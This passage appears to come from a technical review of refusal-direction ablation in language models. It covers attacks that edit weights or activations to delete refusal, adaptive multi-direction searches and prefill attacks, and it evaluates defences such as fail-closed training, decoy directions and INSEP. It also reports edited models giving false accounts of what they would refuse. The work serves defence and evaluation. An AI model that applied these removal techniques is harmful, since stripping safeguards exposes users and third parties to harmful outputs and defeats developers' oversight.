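A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. None of the models predicted better than chance, yet even the unedited Qwen almost always stated a confidence above 0.6, so the edit made an already overconfident model more overconfident. Fafuła argues that the edited models are not simply speaking more freely, since that would have raised confidence in both families. But a model that has become more optimistic and reports its new view faithfully has become less accurate without becoming less honest.

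The study did not include models edited along a random direction, so a different edit of similar size might have had the same effects. The third party's exact procedure is not public, and every prediction came from one role, in Polish. Fafuła had to discard a set of results because the edited Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions. Differences between a published model and an edited copy can therefore come from the accompanying files instead of the deleted direction.

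### What edited models report about themselves

A model can also make false statements about its own behaviour. Arditi and colleagues showed the edited Llama-3 8B five requests and asked which ones it would refuse. It chose the same three as the unedited model and gave incoherent reasons. One of the three asked for instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, although the edit had largely stopped the model from refusing such requests. The model probably had no accurate information about its changed behaviour, so its false answer was probably not a lie.

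*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested self-reports more systematically. In a prefill attack, someone else writes the opening of the model's answer. The researchers asked models whether they had intended an answer, and measured how much more often they said yes for ordinary answers than for prefilled ones. In Gemma 3 27B, deleting the refusal direction reduced this gap to 2.4 percentage points. Deleting random directions left it at 17.6 points on average, close to its original size. In four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, deleting random directions also narrowed the gap, so part of the effect in those models came from disturbing the model in general. MMLU scores stayed within 2.1 points of the originals.

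An unedited model might identify a harmful answer as one it didn't write because it would have refused to write it. Deleting the refusal direction would remove that clue, making the model's reports about itself less accurate without making the model less honest.

### Truthfulness edits that weaken refusal

If refusal and truthfulness share components, editing truthfulness should also affect refusal. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found this effect in Llama-3 8B. They trained a small addition to the model on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions to get a "hallucination" direction, then steered the model away from it.

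| Steering away from hallucination | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| Moderate | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Stronger | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| Strongest | 26.1% | 74.8% |

*Results from Mahmoud and colleagues, whose TruthfulQA scores are not comparable with those of Arditi and colleagues.*

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for shared components by switching off attention heads one at a time. They recorded which heads made wrong answers more likely and which made refusals more likely. The two groups overlapped notably. When the researchers intervened on the 20 heads that contributed most to both, the model answered many more harmful requests. This confirms that the heads matter for refusal, but the researchers had chosen them partly for that reason, and one head can carry several separate signals.

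Both results fit a partial overlap between refusal and honesty better than a single signal with the two behaviours at opposite ends. A single signal is unlikely because removing refusal should then have raised TruthfulQA scores, but in Arditi and colleagues' experiments it lowered them in every model. Mahmoud and colleagues derived their direction from wrong answers rather than lies, so it is clearer evidence of a connection between refusal and accuracy than of one between refusal and honesty.

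### Censored topics

Political censorship shows more directly how a model answers once it stops refusing. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) notes that open models from Chinese developers often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods when asked about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. In some cases the models clearly contain the correct information. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that GLM-Z1 9B answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English but refused questions on some of the same topics in Chinese.

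Sometimes a model gives a sound answer once refusal is removed. In an example from *Refusal Steering* (2025), Qwen3-Next 80B refused to describe what young Chinese people think of their political system, but gave a balanced answer after steering.

Frank tested this more widely by removing either a political direction, estimated from sensitive and ordinary questions, or a safety-refusal direction, estimated from harmful and harmless requests. Human raters classified 32 answers from a panel of models under each condition.

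| Answers out of 32 | Unedited | Political direction removed | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly accurate | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Fabricated or off topic | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Evasive, in line with censorship | 6 | 4 | 5 |

*Counts calculated from Frank's percentages. The remaining answers fell into other categories.*

Frank concludes that these models answer correctly once the political direction is removed, but the number of accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17. Removing the refusal direction did not produce more falsehoods, although the sample is too small to detect a modest change.

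By contrast, with the political direction removed, Qwen3 8B described the wrong event in 39% of its answers (for example, Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen) and gave a wrong date in another 20%. Only 1% of its answers were accurate. According to Frank, this direction also carries factual knowledge about the topics, so the model no longer represented the events properly. If so, the wrong answers were errors rather than lies. But Frank subtracted at least twice the direction's component in this model, which reverses the signal instead of deleting it, so plain ablation might not have produced the wrong answers. Subtracting the refusal direction in the same way produced no wrong events, but the model still refused or evaded most questions.

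In four of the five models that Frank compared, the political and refusal directions were almost at right angles. Such a low cosine similarity is weak evidence that the two mechanisms are separate, but the models' behaviour also suggests that refusal and honesty can vary independently. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that probes detected politically sensitive questions with 94–99% accuracy in four models, whether the model usually answered with facts, evasion or propaganda. Qwen3 8B refused a quarter of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Two Qwen3.5 models released in 2026 refused none, but an automated judge gave them the maximum score for propaganda.

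## Training models to spread refusal over many directions

Ordinary safety training often leaves a model's refusals dependent on one direction, even when other directions also represent refusal. Researchers have therefore tried to train models that keep refusing after an attacker deletes one or more of these directions. If this works for refusal, developers might be able to protect honesty in the same way.

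### How much protection more directions give

Suppose an attacker knows k directions that carry a behaviour. Let Q be a matrix whose columns are k unit vectors at right angles to each other, spanning the same space as the known directions. The operation

x′ = x − QQᵀx

deletes everything the activation x contains in that space. With k = 1, this is ordinary directional ablation.

The columns have to be at right angles because the attacker would otherwise subtract the overlap between two directions twice. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) span the whole plane, so deleting both should reduce the activation (1, 0) to (0, 0). A right-angled basis gives this result, but subtracting the two components separately gives (1, 0) − (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.36, −0.48).

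Deleting the extra directions takes the attacker almost no additional time. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, use the same operation to defend models, and found that it took 0.070 milliseconds with ten directions, compared with 0.059 with one. Weight orthogonalization extends to several directions in the same way, with QQᵀ in place of r rᵀ.

Deleting ten directions doesn't have to do much damage either. A vector with 4,096 entries pointing in a random direction would lose on average 0.24% of its squared length. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer dimensions, so deleting ten badly chosen directions could remove much more. But when Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026), in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, deleted 16 directions chosen to stop refusals from Llama-3.2 1B, its MMLU score fell only from 45.8% to 45.5%,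 though its score in school mathematics fell by about three points.

Spreading a behaviour over many directions is therefore weak protection by itself. It helps if the directions are redundant, if an attacker has trouble finding them, or if the model needs them for other abilities, so that deleting them ruins the model.

The earlier sum-rule example, which has two signals of strength 3, illustrates redundancy if the refusal threshold is lowered from 4 to 2.

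| Signals left | Sum | Threshold 4 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | refuses | refuses |
| One | 3 | complies | refuses |
| Neither | 0 | complies | complies |

With the lower threshold, one signal is enough, and an attacker who deletes signals singly has to delete both.

Deleting a better-chosen direction defeats even the low threshold. Because this model adds its signals, its refusals depend only on the component along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). Deleting that component turns (3, 3) into (0, 0) and makes any other pair of signals sum to zero. The difference in means would point in the diagonal direction if harmless requests produced no signal. The either-or rule does better, but only if the two signals vary separately. Training might produce such a rule by deleting one signal and rewarding the model for still refusing.

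### Fail-closed alignment

An electric lock fails open if it releases the door when the power goes off, and fails closed if the door stays locked. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models fails open, because suppressing one direction is enough to make them comply. Their training method is meant to make it fail closed:

1. Find a direction whose deletion stops the model from refusing harmful requests, using the search method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
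2. Add it to the directions found in earlier rounds, and construct the operation that deletes all of them together.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while that operation is running. On harmless requests, run the model normally and train it to stay close to the original.
4. Repeat with the newly trained model.

The model cannot use any of the earlier directions during step 3, so it has to learn another way to refuse. Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds. The original model wrote the training refusals, because refusals from a different model would also have taught a different style. In Gemma 2 2B, using refusals and answers from other sources weakened the defence and made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

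The best evidence that the method creates redundancy comes from a comparison in Llama-3 8B. Coalson and Hong trained a second copy while deleting only the newest direction in each round, so it could still rely on older ones. Both versions had five directions that noticeably increased refusal of harmless requests when added alone. But when they deleted all ten directions together, the second copy complied with 97% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for the model trained by the full method.

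The ten directions may not be ten independent refusal signals. Directions six to ten were almost absent from the model's activations on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds produced non-linear mechanisms instead. They have not located what still causes refusal after all ten deletions. It could be a mechanism that deleting directions can't disable, or an eleventh direction that a new search would find.

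They mainly tested the method against jailbreaks, which work through the prompt. In models without this training, all six jailbreaks lowered activations along the usual refusal direction, in some cases by 83%. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and how often each model answered questions from a set of 50 that sound dangerous but are harmless.

| Model | Successful attacks, before → after training | Harmless questions answered, before → after training |
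|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% |
| Llama-3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% |

*Results from Coalson and Hong, with attack success averaged over six jailbreaks.*

After fail-closed training, the attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across the five models. They succeeded 2.1% of the time against the best of four rival defences, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but that defence also made models refuse more harmless requests. The main drawback of fail-closed training is also extra refusals of harmless questions, which were severe in Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Scores on general tests fell by less than one point. Each training step took about twice as much computation as in ordinary fine-tuning.

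Jailbreaks still weakened the five active directions in the trained Llama-3 8B, with two of the attacks cutting the first two directions by more than half and the other three by 25–45%. This fits the idea that enough of the signal survives to cause refusal. By contrast, in a model trained by one of the rival methods, one jailbreak nearly eliminated the refusal direction and succeeded 82% of the time. When Coalson and Hong restored that direction, the attack stopped working altogether, while adding a random vector of the same size made almost no difference.

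A model that resists jailbreaks may not withstand someone who has its weights. Coalson and Hong came closest to testing this by deleting either the difference in means or a direction found by search. In Llama-3 8B, these deletions produced harmful answers 92% and 93% of the time, respectively, before training, and 0% and 17% after. Across four models, the trained versions gave harmful answers 2.5% of the time on average. Coalson and Hong deleted the directions from the activations, but the result should also hold for the equivalent weight edit.

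Fail-closed alignment has not been tested against an attacker who keeps searching the finished model for new directions and deletes each one from the weights along with the previous ones. This adaptive attack would test the method's central claim most directly. The experiment that deleted ten directions together used those found during training, which the model had already learned to do without.

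Two other tests gave mixed results. Coalson and Hong switched off individual units that mattered for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. Three of four models without this training then complied with at least 85% of harmful requests while losing less than 8% of their accuracy. The trained versions lost about 19% before they complied that often, which suggests that refusal had become harder to separate from other abilities. But when the researchers wrote the first few words of a compliant answer, the trained Llama-3 8B, which had the best jailbreak results, continued with harmful content 84–88% of the time. Anyone who runs the model can do the same.

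### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusal is easy to delete because most refusals are short and formulaic. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, they kept the training procedure the same but trained the model on longer refusals written by GPT-4o. These give a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, then explain why the request is wrong. When asked how to fake email addresses for a phishing attack, the trained model first explains what email spoofing is, then says that it cannot help.

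They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 of these refusals and 5,711 ordinary answers. They then estimated new refusal directions for each trained model and edited its weights along the direction that removed the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent.

| Model | Refusal of harmful requests, before → after edit | MMLU, before → after edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, original | 100.0% → 20.7% | 47.5% → 46.8% |
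| Llama-2 7B, longer refusals | 100.0% → 92.7% | 46.4% → 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1% → 15.1% | 65.6% → 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, longer refusals | 100.0% → 90.9% | 65.0% → 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8% → 13.6% | 60.9% → 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, longer refusals | 100.0% → 96.7% | 59.6% → 54.4% |

*Results from Abu Shairah and colleagues.*

The defence worked against an adaptive weight edit along one direction. In two of the models, the edit also did more damage than it did to the originals, lowering MMLU scores by about five points. The edited Qwen2.5 1.5B became much worse at predicting web text, with perplexity rising from 26.7 to 49.5. In those models, the deleted direction seems to have been partly needed for tasks other than refusal.

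The evidence is weaker for Abu Shairah and colleagues' conclusion that the longer refusals spread the signal over many directions. They found that harmful and harmless requests stayed further apart in the trained models' activations after the edit. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the edit reduced the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of request by 13% in the trained model and 38% in the original. This shows that the edit removed less of the difference from the trained model, but not how many directions carried the rest. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* points out another possibility, self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a deleted component. A model that compensates more strongly would keep more of its refusals without having more refusal directions.

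The timing of the refusal might also matter. The attack estimates its direction from activations at the end of the prompt, where an ordinary model is about to produce "I'm sorry". The trained model first gives an overview of the topic and declines several sentences later, so the estimate may miss what causes the refusal. The model's resistance would then depend on which token positions the attacker used.

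Abu Shairah and colleagues did not fine-tune a copy on the same requests with short refusals, so some of the benefit may come from additional safety training of any kind. They also did not try deleting several directions. Their main measure came from a judge that classified answers as safe or unsafe. A neutral overview with no refusal after it could count as safe, so the scores might overstate how often the edited models declined. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *INSEP* that the original evaluation of longer refusals tested only ablation as an attack and compared the method with no rival defence.

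### More varied openings

The longer refusals also differ in how they begin, since each opens with its own topic. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, gives a reason the opening could matter more than the length. During training, each example pushes the model's last activation in a direction that raises the score of the correct next token. If every refusal starts with "I", all the examples push in nearly the same direction at the first token. The pushes differ when refusals start with many different words, and refusal may then become less concentrated in the activations.

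Labunets measures this concentration by the stable rank. Take a set of harmful requests, subtract the average harmless activation from the activation for each one, and make the results the rows of a matrix M. Then

sr(M) = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂²

The numerator is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The denominator is the largest part of that sum that any one direction can account for. If the rows are (3, 0) and (3, 0), the sum is 18 and one direction accounts for all of it, so the stable rank is 1. If the rows are (3, 0) and (0, 3), no direction accounts for more than 9 of the 18, so the stable rank is 2. If the rows are (3, 0) and (0, 1), the stable rank is 10/9, or about 1.1, because a weak second direction adds little to it.

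In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, Labunets found stable ranks of only about 1 to 3 across sets of 60 harmful requests. If each row of the matrix of training targets marks the first token a refusal should have, the stable rank of that matrix is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if every refusal starts with "I", 2 if half of them do and no other first token is more common, and 16 if 16 first tokens are equally common. The stable rank of the model's activations need not be close to this number, because the later layers transform the training signal on its way back to the earlier ones.

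To test the effect on refusal, Labunets trained copies of the model to decline the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens to open the refusals. Labunets stopped training each copy when it first refused at least 60% of the questions, to keep the copies comparable. More varied openings raised the stable rank, and deleting the difference in means then removed fewer refusals. Labunets computed the difference in means from the same questions used in the test, which favoured the attacker. The resistance is therefore not due to a direction that failed to carry over to new questions.

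Because the copies differed mainly in their refusals, the experiment is reasonable evidence that repetitive openings make refusal easier to delete. But it covers only one small model, 40 questions, and refusal behaviour that was only partly trained. Labunets did not try deleting more than one direction, and a stable rank of 2 or 3 gives little reason to expect refusal to survive the removal of several. Stable rank also measures where activations vary, not what causes refusal, so a direction could raise it without contributing to refusals. Labunets thinks varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence.

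### Representation matching

Merchan and colleagues tried to remove the difference that the attack measures. They trained Llama-3.2 1B with a penalty on the distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests at every layer. If the averages were equal, the difference in means would be zero, and the attacker would have no direction to delete.

A model could satisfy this penalty by treating all requests alike, so they combined it with distillation, which trains the new model to reproduce the original's next-token probabilities. For comparison, they trained two other copies on the same requests and answers, one with neither the penalty nor distillation and one with only distillation.

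They attacked each model by deleting up to 20 directions one at a time, estimating the next direction on the edited model after each deletion. The table's last column gives the number of deletions after which refusal of harmful requests was reliably below 30%.

| Version of Llama-3.2 1B | Harmful requests refused before any deletion | Harmless requests refused before any deletion | Deletions needed |
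|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 7.8% | 4 |
| Trained on the same answers only | 98.6% | 6.2% | 5 |
| Distillation only | 97.8% | 3.6% | 5 |
| Matching with distillation | 95.2% | 3.6% | 11 |
| Matching without distillation | 92.6% | 13.8% | more than 20 |

*Results from Merchan and colleagues.*

The controls show that extra training or distillation alone explains little of the rise from 4 to 11. Matching without distillation looks even stronger, but that model also refused more harmless requests from the start. If a test counts only harmful requests, a general tendency to refuse can look like robustness.

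Further checks on other datasets supported the result. Merchan and colleagues deleted the directions they had already found while the models answered requests from these datasets. The matched model needed eight deletions and the original needed only one.

Other checks reversed this result. The main test followed a published rule that excludes the last fifth of the layers from the search for directions. When the search included every layer, the matched model needed only three deletions, and two of the three directions came from the excluded layers. Training had apparently moved some of the refusal signal into those layers. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a model from another family, matching reduced the number of deletions needed from two to one.

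The original Llama never fell reliably below 30% in the search over all layers, even after 20 deletions. This does not mean that it was robust, because the search takes the most promising direction at each step and never reconsiders it, so having more candidates can leave it with a worse set of directions. Merchan and colleagues therefore also ran an adaptive attack that optimized a set of directions together against each model.

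| Directions deleted together | Original: harmful requests refused | Matching with distillation: harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% | 68.0% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 22.2% |
| 16 | 26.8% | 17.6% |

*Results of the adaptive attack by Merchan and colleagues.*

Matching helped against the deletion of one direction but hurt against the deletion of four or more. Simple probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests with about 99% accuracy in every version, so bringing the averages closer had not hidden the information. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. They conclude that matching redistributes refusal relative to one way of searching for it but does not protect it against deletion in general.

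*Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes a different defence, accepts the criticism that durability tests mislead unless the attack is derived afresh from the defended model. The matching study shows that even a freshly derived attack can be too weak a test. Merchan and colleagues derived the directions afresh in the main test, but the defence still looked more than twice as strong as the original because the search followed a rule designed for ordinary models.

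Models held up better when they were trained to refuse while their refusal directions were deleted. Merchan and colleagues tested an earlier method that works on the same principle as fail-closed alignment but does not accumulate directions over several rounds. After one pass through the training data, the model refused more than 30% of harmful requests in every adaptive test, and 75.8% with 16 directions deleted. But it also refused 18–26% of harmless requests in those tests. In a smaller experiment that added distillation, refusals of harmless requests fell to 1.6%, but the MMLU score dropped by 3.7 points. No version in that experiment met the researchers' standards for both refusal and capability.

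An attacker can also fine-tune the model instead of deleting directions. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned seven defended versions of Llama-3.2 1B on harmful examples for 100 steps. All seven ended within 0.07 of the undefended model on a harm scale from 0 to 1. The seven did not include longer refusals or fail-closed alignment, but neither method is designed to stop further training.

### What would carry over to honesty

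All these experiments concern refusal. No published study appears to have trained a model to spread honesty over many directions and then tested whether an attacker could remove it.

The closest work is on resistance to steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes a test of whether a model that can detect steering can also resist it. The experimenters steer the model towards a plausible wrong answer on each of 150 factual questions. They compute separate steering vectors for the original and the trained model, and count steering as successful only if the model gives the intended wrong answer rather than gibberish. A test of honesty spread over many directions could use the same design and also check that the model still represents the right answer.

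Some models resist steering a little without special training. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Llama-3.3 70B was steered off topic, it interrupted itself in 3.8% of cases with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. Switching off 26 internal features reduced these renewed attempts to answer by 25%. The experiment did not test steering toward lying. McKenzie and colleagues note that such resistance could also block helpful steering, because the model cannot distinguish it from harmful steering. A model trained to resist all steering of its honesty might resist a developer's attempt to correct it.

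The algebra of deleting k directions is the same for honesty as for refusal, and experiments on honesty also need controls and adaptive tests. Honesty might be harder to delete than refusal, because honest answers open in many different ways, and training on them may spread the behaviour over more directions than training on "I'm sorry" does. Admissions of ignorance or error are more formulaic and might be easier to delete. Nobody has measured the stable rank of honesty to check this.

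The training loop of fail-closed alignment is harder to apply to honesty. Its first step needs a direction whose deletion stops the behaviour, and no experiment has identified one. Adding a deception direction also does not reliably produce lies. In *Rift* (2026), a direction computed from lying and honest answers never produced a specific, plausible false answer in eight attempts. At moderate strength it made the model say it was unsure, and at high strength it produced nonsense such as "Snowfall" in place of Everest. Luikham made a larger model fabricate by adding a direction, so a developer could train a model to stay honest while such a direction is added. This training would protect the model against the deception directions the developer had found, but not necessarily against deleting whatever normally keeps it honest.

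Honest answers would also be harder to collect for training than refusals. Coalson and Hong could take refusals from the original model and use a list of keywords to discard everything else. An honest answer has no fixed wording, so a developer would have to check each one against the model's belief, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) does with the MASK benchmark. During training, a model could also change its belief to match its statement, which would raise its honesty score but make it less accurate.

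Developers would also need a different measure of side effects for honesty training. A model that refuses too readily turns down harmless questions, but one with too much honesty training might be unable to write fiction, play a villain or argue an assigned side in a debate.

It is also unclear how many honesty mechanisms a developer would have to protect. Herbster and colleagues used one direction to correct dishonesty from several sources, but researchers using probes have found partly separate directions for different kinds of truth and lying. If those separate directions also control what a model says, training that protects honest answers about plain facts could leave the model as easy as before to push into flattering its users.

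## Tests of defences and of successive model releases

Researchers who propose a defence against ablation usually choose their own models, attacks and measures of success, so their results are hard to compare. In 2026, Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences under the same five attacks and found that one with strong published results did worse than no defence.

### Training refusal to survive ablation

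Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) proposed ReFAT, a defence against jailbreaks, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They found that four kinds of jailbreak all moved activations away from the refusal direction, and that restoring the lost component largely disabled the attacks. Ablating the refusal direction during training could therefore simulate jailbreaks without the need to search for new ones.

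ReFAT fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while deleting its refusal direction in a random share of cases. It doesn't delete the direction on harmless requests. Because the weights change during training, ReFAT re-estimates the direction every few steps. Unlike fail-closed alignment, it deletes only the latest estimate, so the model can still rely on directions from earlier steps.

| Model | Undefended | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
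|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

*Share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer after ablation, from Yu and colleagues.*

The middle column gives results for models trained on the same refusals without ablation. Comparison with these results shows that most of the benefit in Llama and Mistral came from the ablation. MMLU scores changed by less than one point. Mistral answered 88.4% of harmless requests that sound risky, down from 92.4%, while the rates for the other two models barely changed.

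Ablation still affected how the defended Llama replied. After ablation, the original model called a request for how to steal someone's identity "a sneaky question" and listed the steps. The ReFAT version opened just as playfully, with "The old 'don't do this' alert!", but then declined.

### Planting a false or disguised signal

Another defence distorts the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) repurpose a few units that normally contribute little in the model's small networks. When the refusal signal activates these units, they add a large vector at right angles to it. This decoy appears mainly on harmful requests, so it dominates the difference in means, and the attacker deletes mostly the decoy.

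Suppose the first entry of an activation carries refusal and the second carries the decoy. Both are zero for harmless requests. An early layer writes the decoy, and a later layer writes most of the refusal signal. (The example leaves out the faint early refusal signal that triggers the decoy.) A harmful request then produces (0, 12) after the early layer and (3, 12) after the later layer.

An attacker who computes a difference in means at each layer gets the directions (0, 1) and roughly (0.24, 0.97). Deleting the first direction removes the decoy. The later layer then adds (3, 0), and deleting the second direction leaves about (2.8, −0.7), so most of the refusal signal remains. Without the decoy, the second direction would have been (1, 0), and deleting it would have removed the entire signal.

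Muhamed and colleagues prove that a strong decoy limits the overlap between the attacker's direction and the refusal directions. But a small overlap doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse after the attack. In the example, deleting (0.24, 0.97) from the full activation (3, 12) removes both signals, because the activation lies entirely along that direction. So experiments are needed to determine whether the defence works.

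In Llama-3 8B, the decoy cut the success of standard ablation from 85% to 1.8%, and success stayed below 10% in all six model families tested. Each run took about two minutes on one processor and left the rest of the weights unchanged. Muhamed and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, which estimates a new direction after each deletion and removes all the directions found so far. The adaptive attack succeeded up to 65% of the time against the decoy, compared with 58% against the best defence that required training.

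*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) disguises the refusal signal by editing the matrices that write it, so that they write small random vectors, called aliases, instead. The method then edits the matrices in later layers that read from the residual stream, so that they respond to an alias much as they did to the original signal.

After applying the defence, Truong re-estimated the refusal direction and deleted it. On a score where higher values mean more refusal, Llama-3 8B ended at 7.8 with the defence and 5.7 without it. Gemma 2 9B ended at −1.3 with the defence and −16.0 without it, still far below its score of about 7 before the attack. The defence also cut Gemma's score on school mathematics from 56.2% to 33.6%.

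Decoys and aliases work only if the developer keeps the original weights private. If an undefended copy is already public, an attacker can edit that copy instead.

### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues developed, tries to leave the attacker with no useful direction to find. It trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference in means. To measure how well a direction separates them, take the component of each activation along it and compute

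separability = (m₁ − m₀)² / (v₁ + v₀)

where m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of these components for harmful requests, and m₀ and v₀ are the same for harmless ones. The ratio measures how far apart the two groups are compared with how widely each is spread out.

If two harmful requests have components 4 and 6 and two harmless ones have 0 and 2, the means are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, so the separability is (5 − 1)²/(1 + 1) = 8. If training changes the components to 1 and 5 for the harmful requests and 0 and 4 for the harmless ones, the groups overlap and the separability falls to 1/8. Scaling every component by the same factor leaves the separability unchanged, so training cannot lower it just by shrinking the activations.

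At each training step, INSEP picks the harmful and harmless requests that are currently easiest to separate and makes them harder to separate. It also trains the model to keep giving its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests, so the model cannot treat all requests alike. The model also learns to refuse even when someone else has written a compliant opening to its answer.

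In Llama-3.2 1B, the AUROC along the difference in means fell from 0.997 to 0.488, about chance, but the best linear classifier still scored 0.999. The information remained along other directions, as in Merchan and colleagues' matched models.

Brugere and colleagues therefore deleted the direction that this classifier used. They scored harm from 0 to 1 according to how far the model complied with harmful requests. In the undefended model, deleting the classifier's direction gave a harm score of 0.40, compared with 0.54 for deleting the difference in means. With INSEP, both deletions gave scores below 0.04. The direction that was easiest to read from the activations was again not the one that best controlled behaviour. The classifier's direction probably reflects what the requests are about, because it already separates them at the undefended model's first layer, before any refusal processing.

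### Seven defences against five attacks

Earlier studies had tested each defence against at most one ablation attack. Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six other defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, training each defence three times from different random starting points. Four of the attacks edit the weights: one deletes the difference in means, another applies the corrected version that Marshall and colleagues proposed, a third deletes several directions at once, and a fourth searches automatically for the best edit. The fifth attack supplies the opening of the model's answer.

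A low harm score can simply mean that a defence has broken the model, since gibberish, evasion and blanket refusal are all harmless. The researchers therefore multiplied three quantities:

composite = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of MMLU score kept)

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests refused. Because the lowest of the three is used, fluent text cannot make up for refusing everything. The last factor cannot exceed 1, so there is no bonus for a higher MMLU score.

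Latent adversarial training is a defence that trains a model to behave safely while an optimizer disturbs its activations. In Llama-3.2 1B, it had a harm score of 0.003 but a composite of just 0.087, because the model refused 87% of harmless requests and kept 66% of its MMLU score (0.997 × 0.132 × 0.66 = 0.087). INSEP had a harm score of 0.088 in the same model, about 30 times as high, but a composite of 0.833.

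| Defence | Composite, average harm over attacks | Composite, most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| Abliteration-resistant tuning | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.378 | 0.326 |

*Averages over eight models (seven for refusal aliases), from Brugere and colleagues.*

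Representation rerouting trains a model to divert its activations when it processes harmful content. Abliteration-resistant tuning, like ReFAT, trains a model to keep refusing after ablation, and Booster is meant to resist harmful fine-tuning. The second column matters more for published weights, because an attacker can try every attack and use the one that works best. In that column, every defence scored higher on average than an undefended model, but only INSEP stayed above 0.5.

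ReFAT's result in the comparison is hard to reconcile with its original paper. Yu and colleagues reported that ReFAT reduced ablation's success rate from 53–93% to 10–21%. In the comparison, ablating the difference in means gave an average harm score of 0.64 with ReFAT and 0.46 without it. Both studies tested a version of Mistral 7B, on which the success rate fell from 85.6% to 21.1% in the original study, but the harm score fell only from 0.72 to 0.59 in the comparison.

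ReFAT has no public code, so Brugere and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper and trained it on different data. Their attack also chose where in each defended model to estimate the direction, which may have made it stronger than the original attack. They tried 100 configurations of ReFAT on Qwen2.5 7B, and the best of those they reported scored 0.398, still below the undefended model. But they did not vary the learning rate or the training data, so their version may still be weaker than the original ReFAT. They also rebuilt refusal aliases and abliteration-resistant tuning from papers.

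INSEP's lead also calls for caution, because its developers designed the benchmark. The benchmark's attacks estimated directions from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. In a check on Llama-3.2 1B with unrelated prompts, ablation still produced a harm score of only 0.03 with INSEP, compared with 0.49 without it. Unlike most of the other defences, INSEP was also trained against prewritten openings. Leaving out that attack changed the results little. INSEP scored 0.789 and the next-best defence scored 0.540.

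Other checks showed weaknesses in INSEP. When the attacker could estimate the direction from more places in the prompt, the worst harm score for Llama-3.2 1B was 0.33 with INSEP, compared with 0.80 without a defence. In Phi-4, INSEP raised refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 22%.

Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that their main limit is not testing an attacker who re-optimizes the direction on the defended model. Their attacks estimate new differences in means after training, but INSEP specifically trains the model to make that estimate useless. A stronger attacker would search for any direction whose deletion stops refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues did. Merchan and colleagues' matched models also looked robust until an optimized attack removed their refusals more easily than the original model's. Until someone runs such an attack on INSEP, its score is evidence of resistance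 only to existing methods of estimating which direction to delete.

### Older and newer releases

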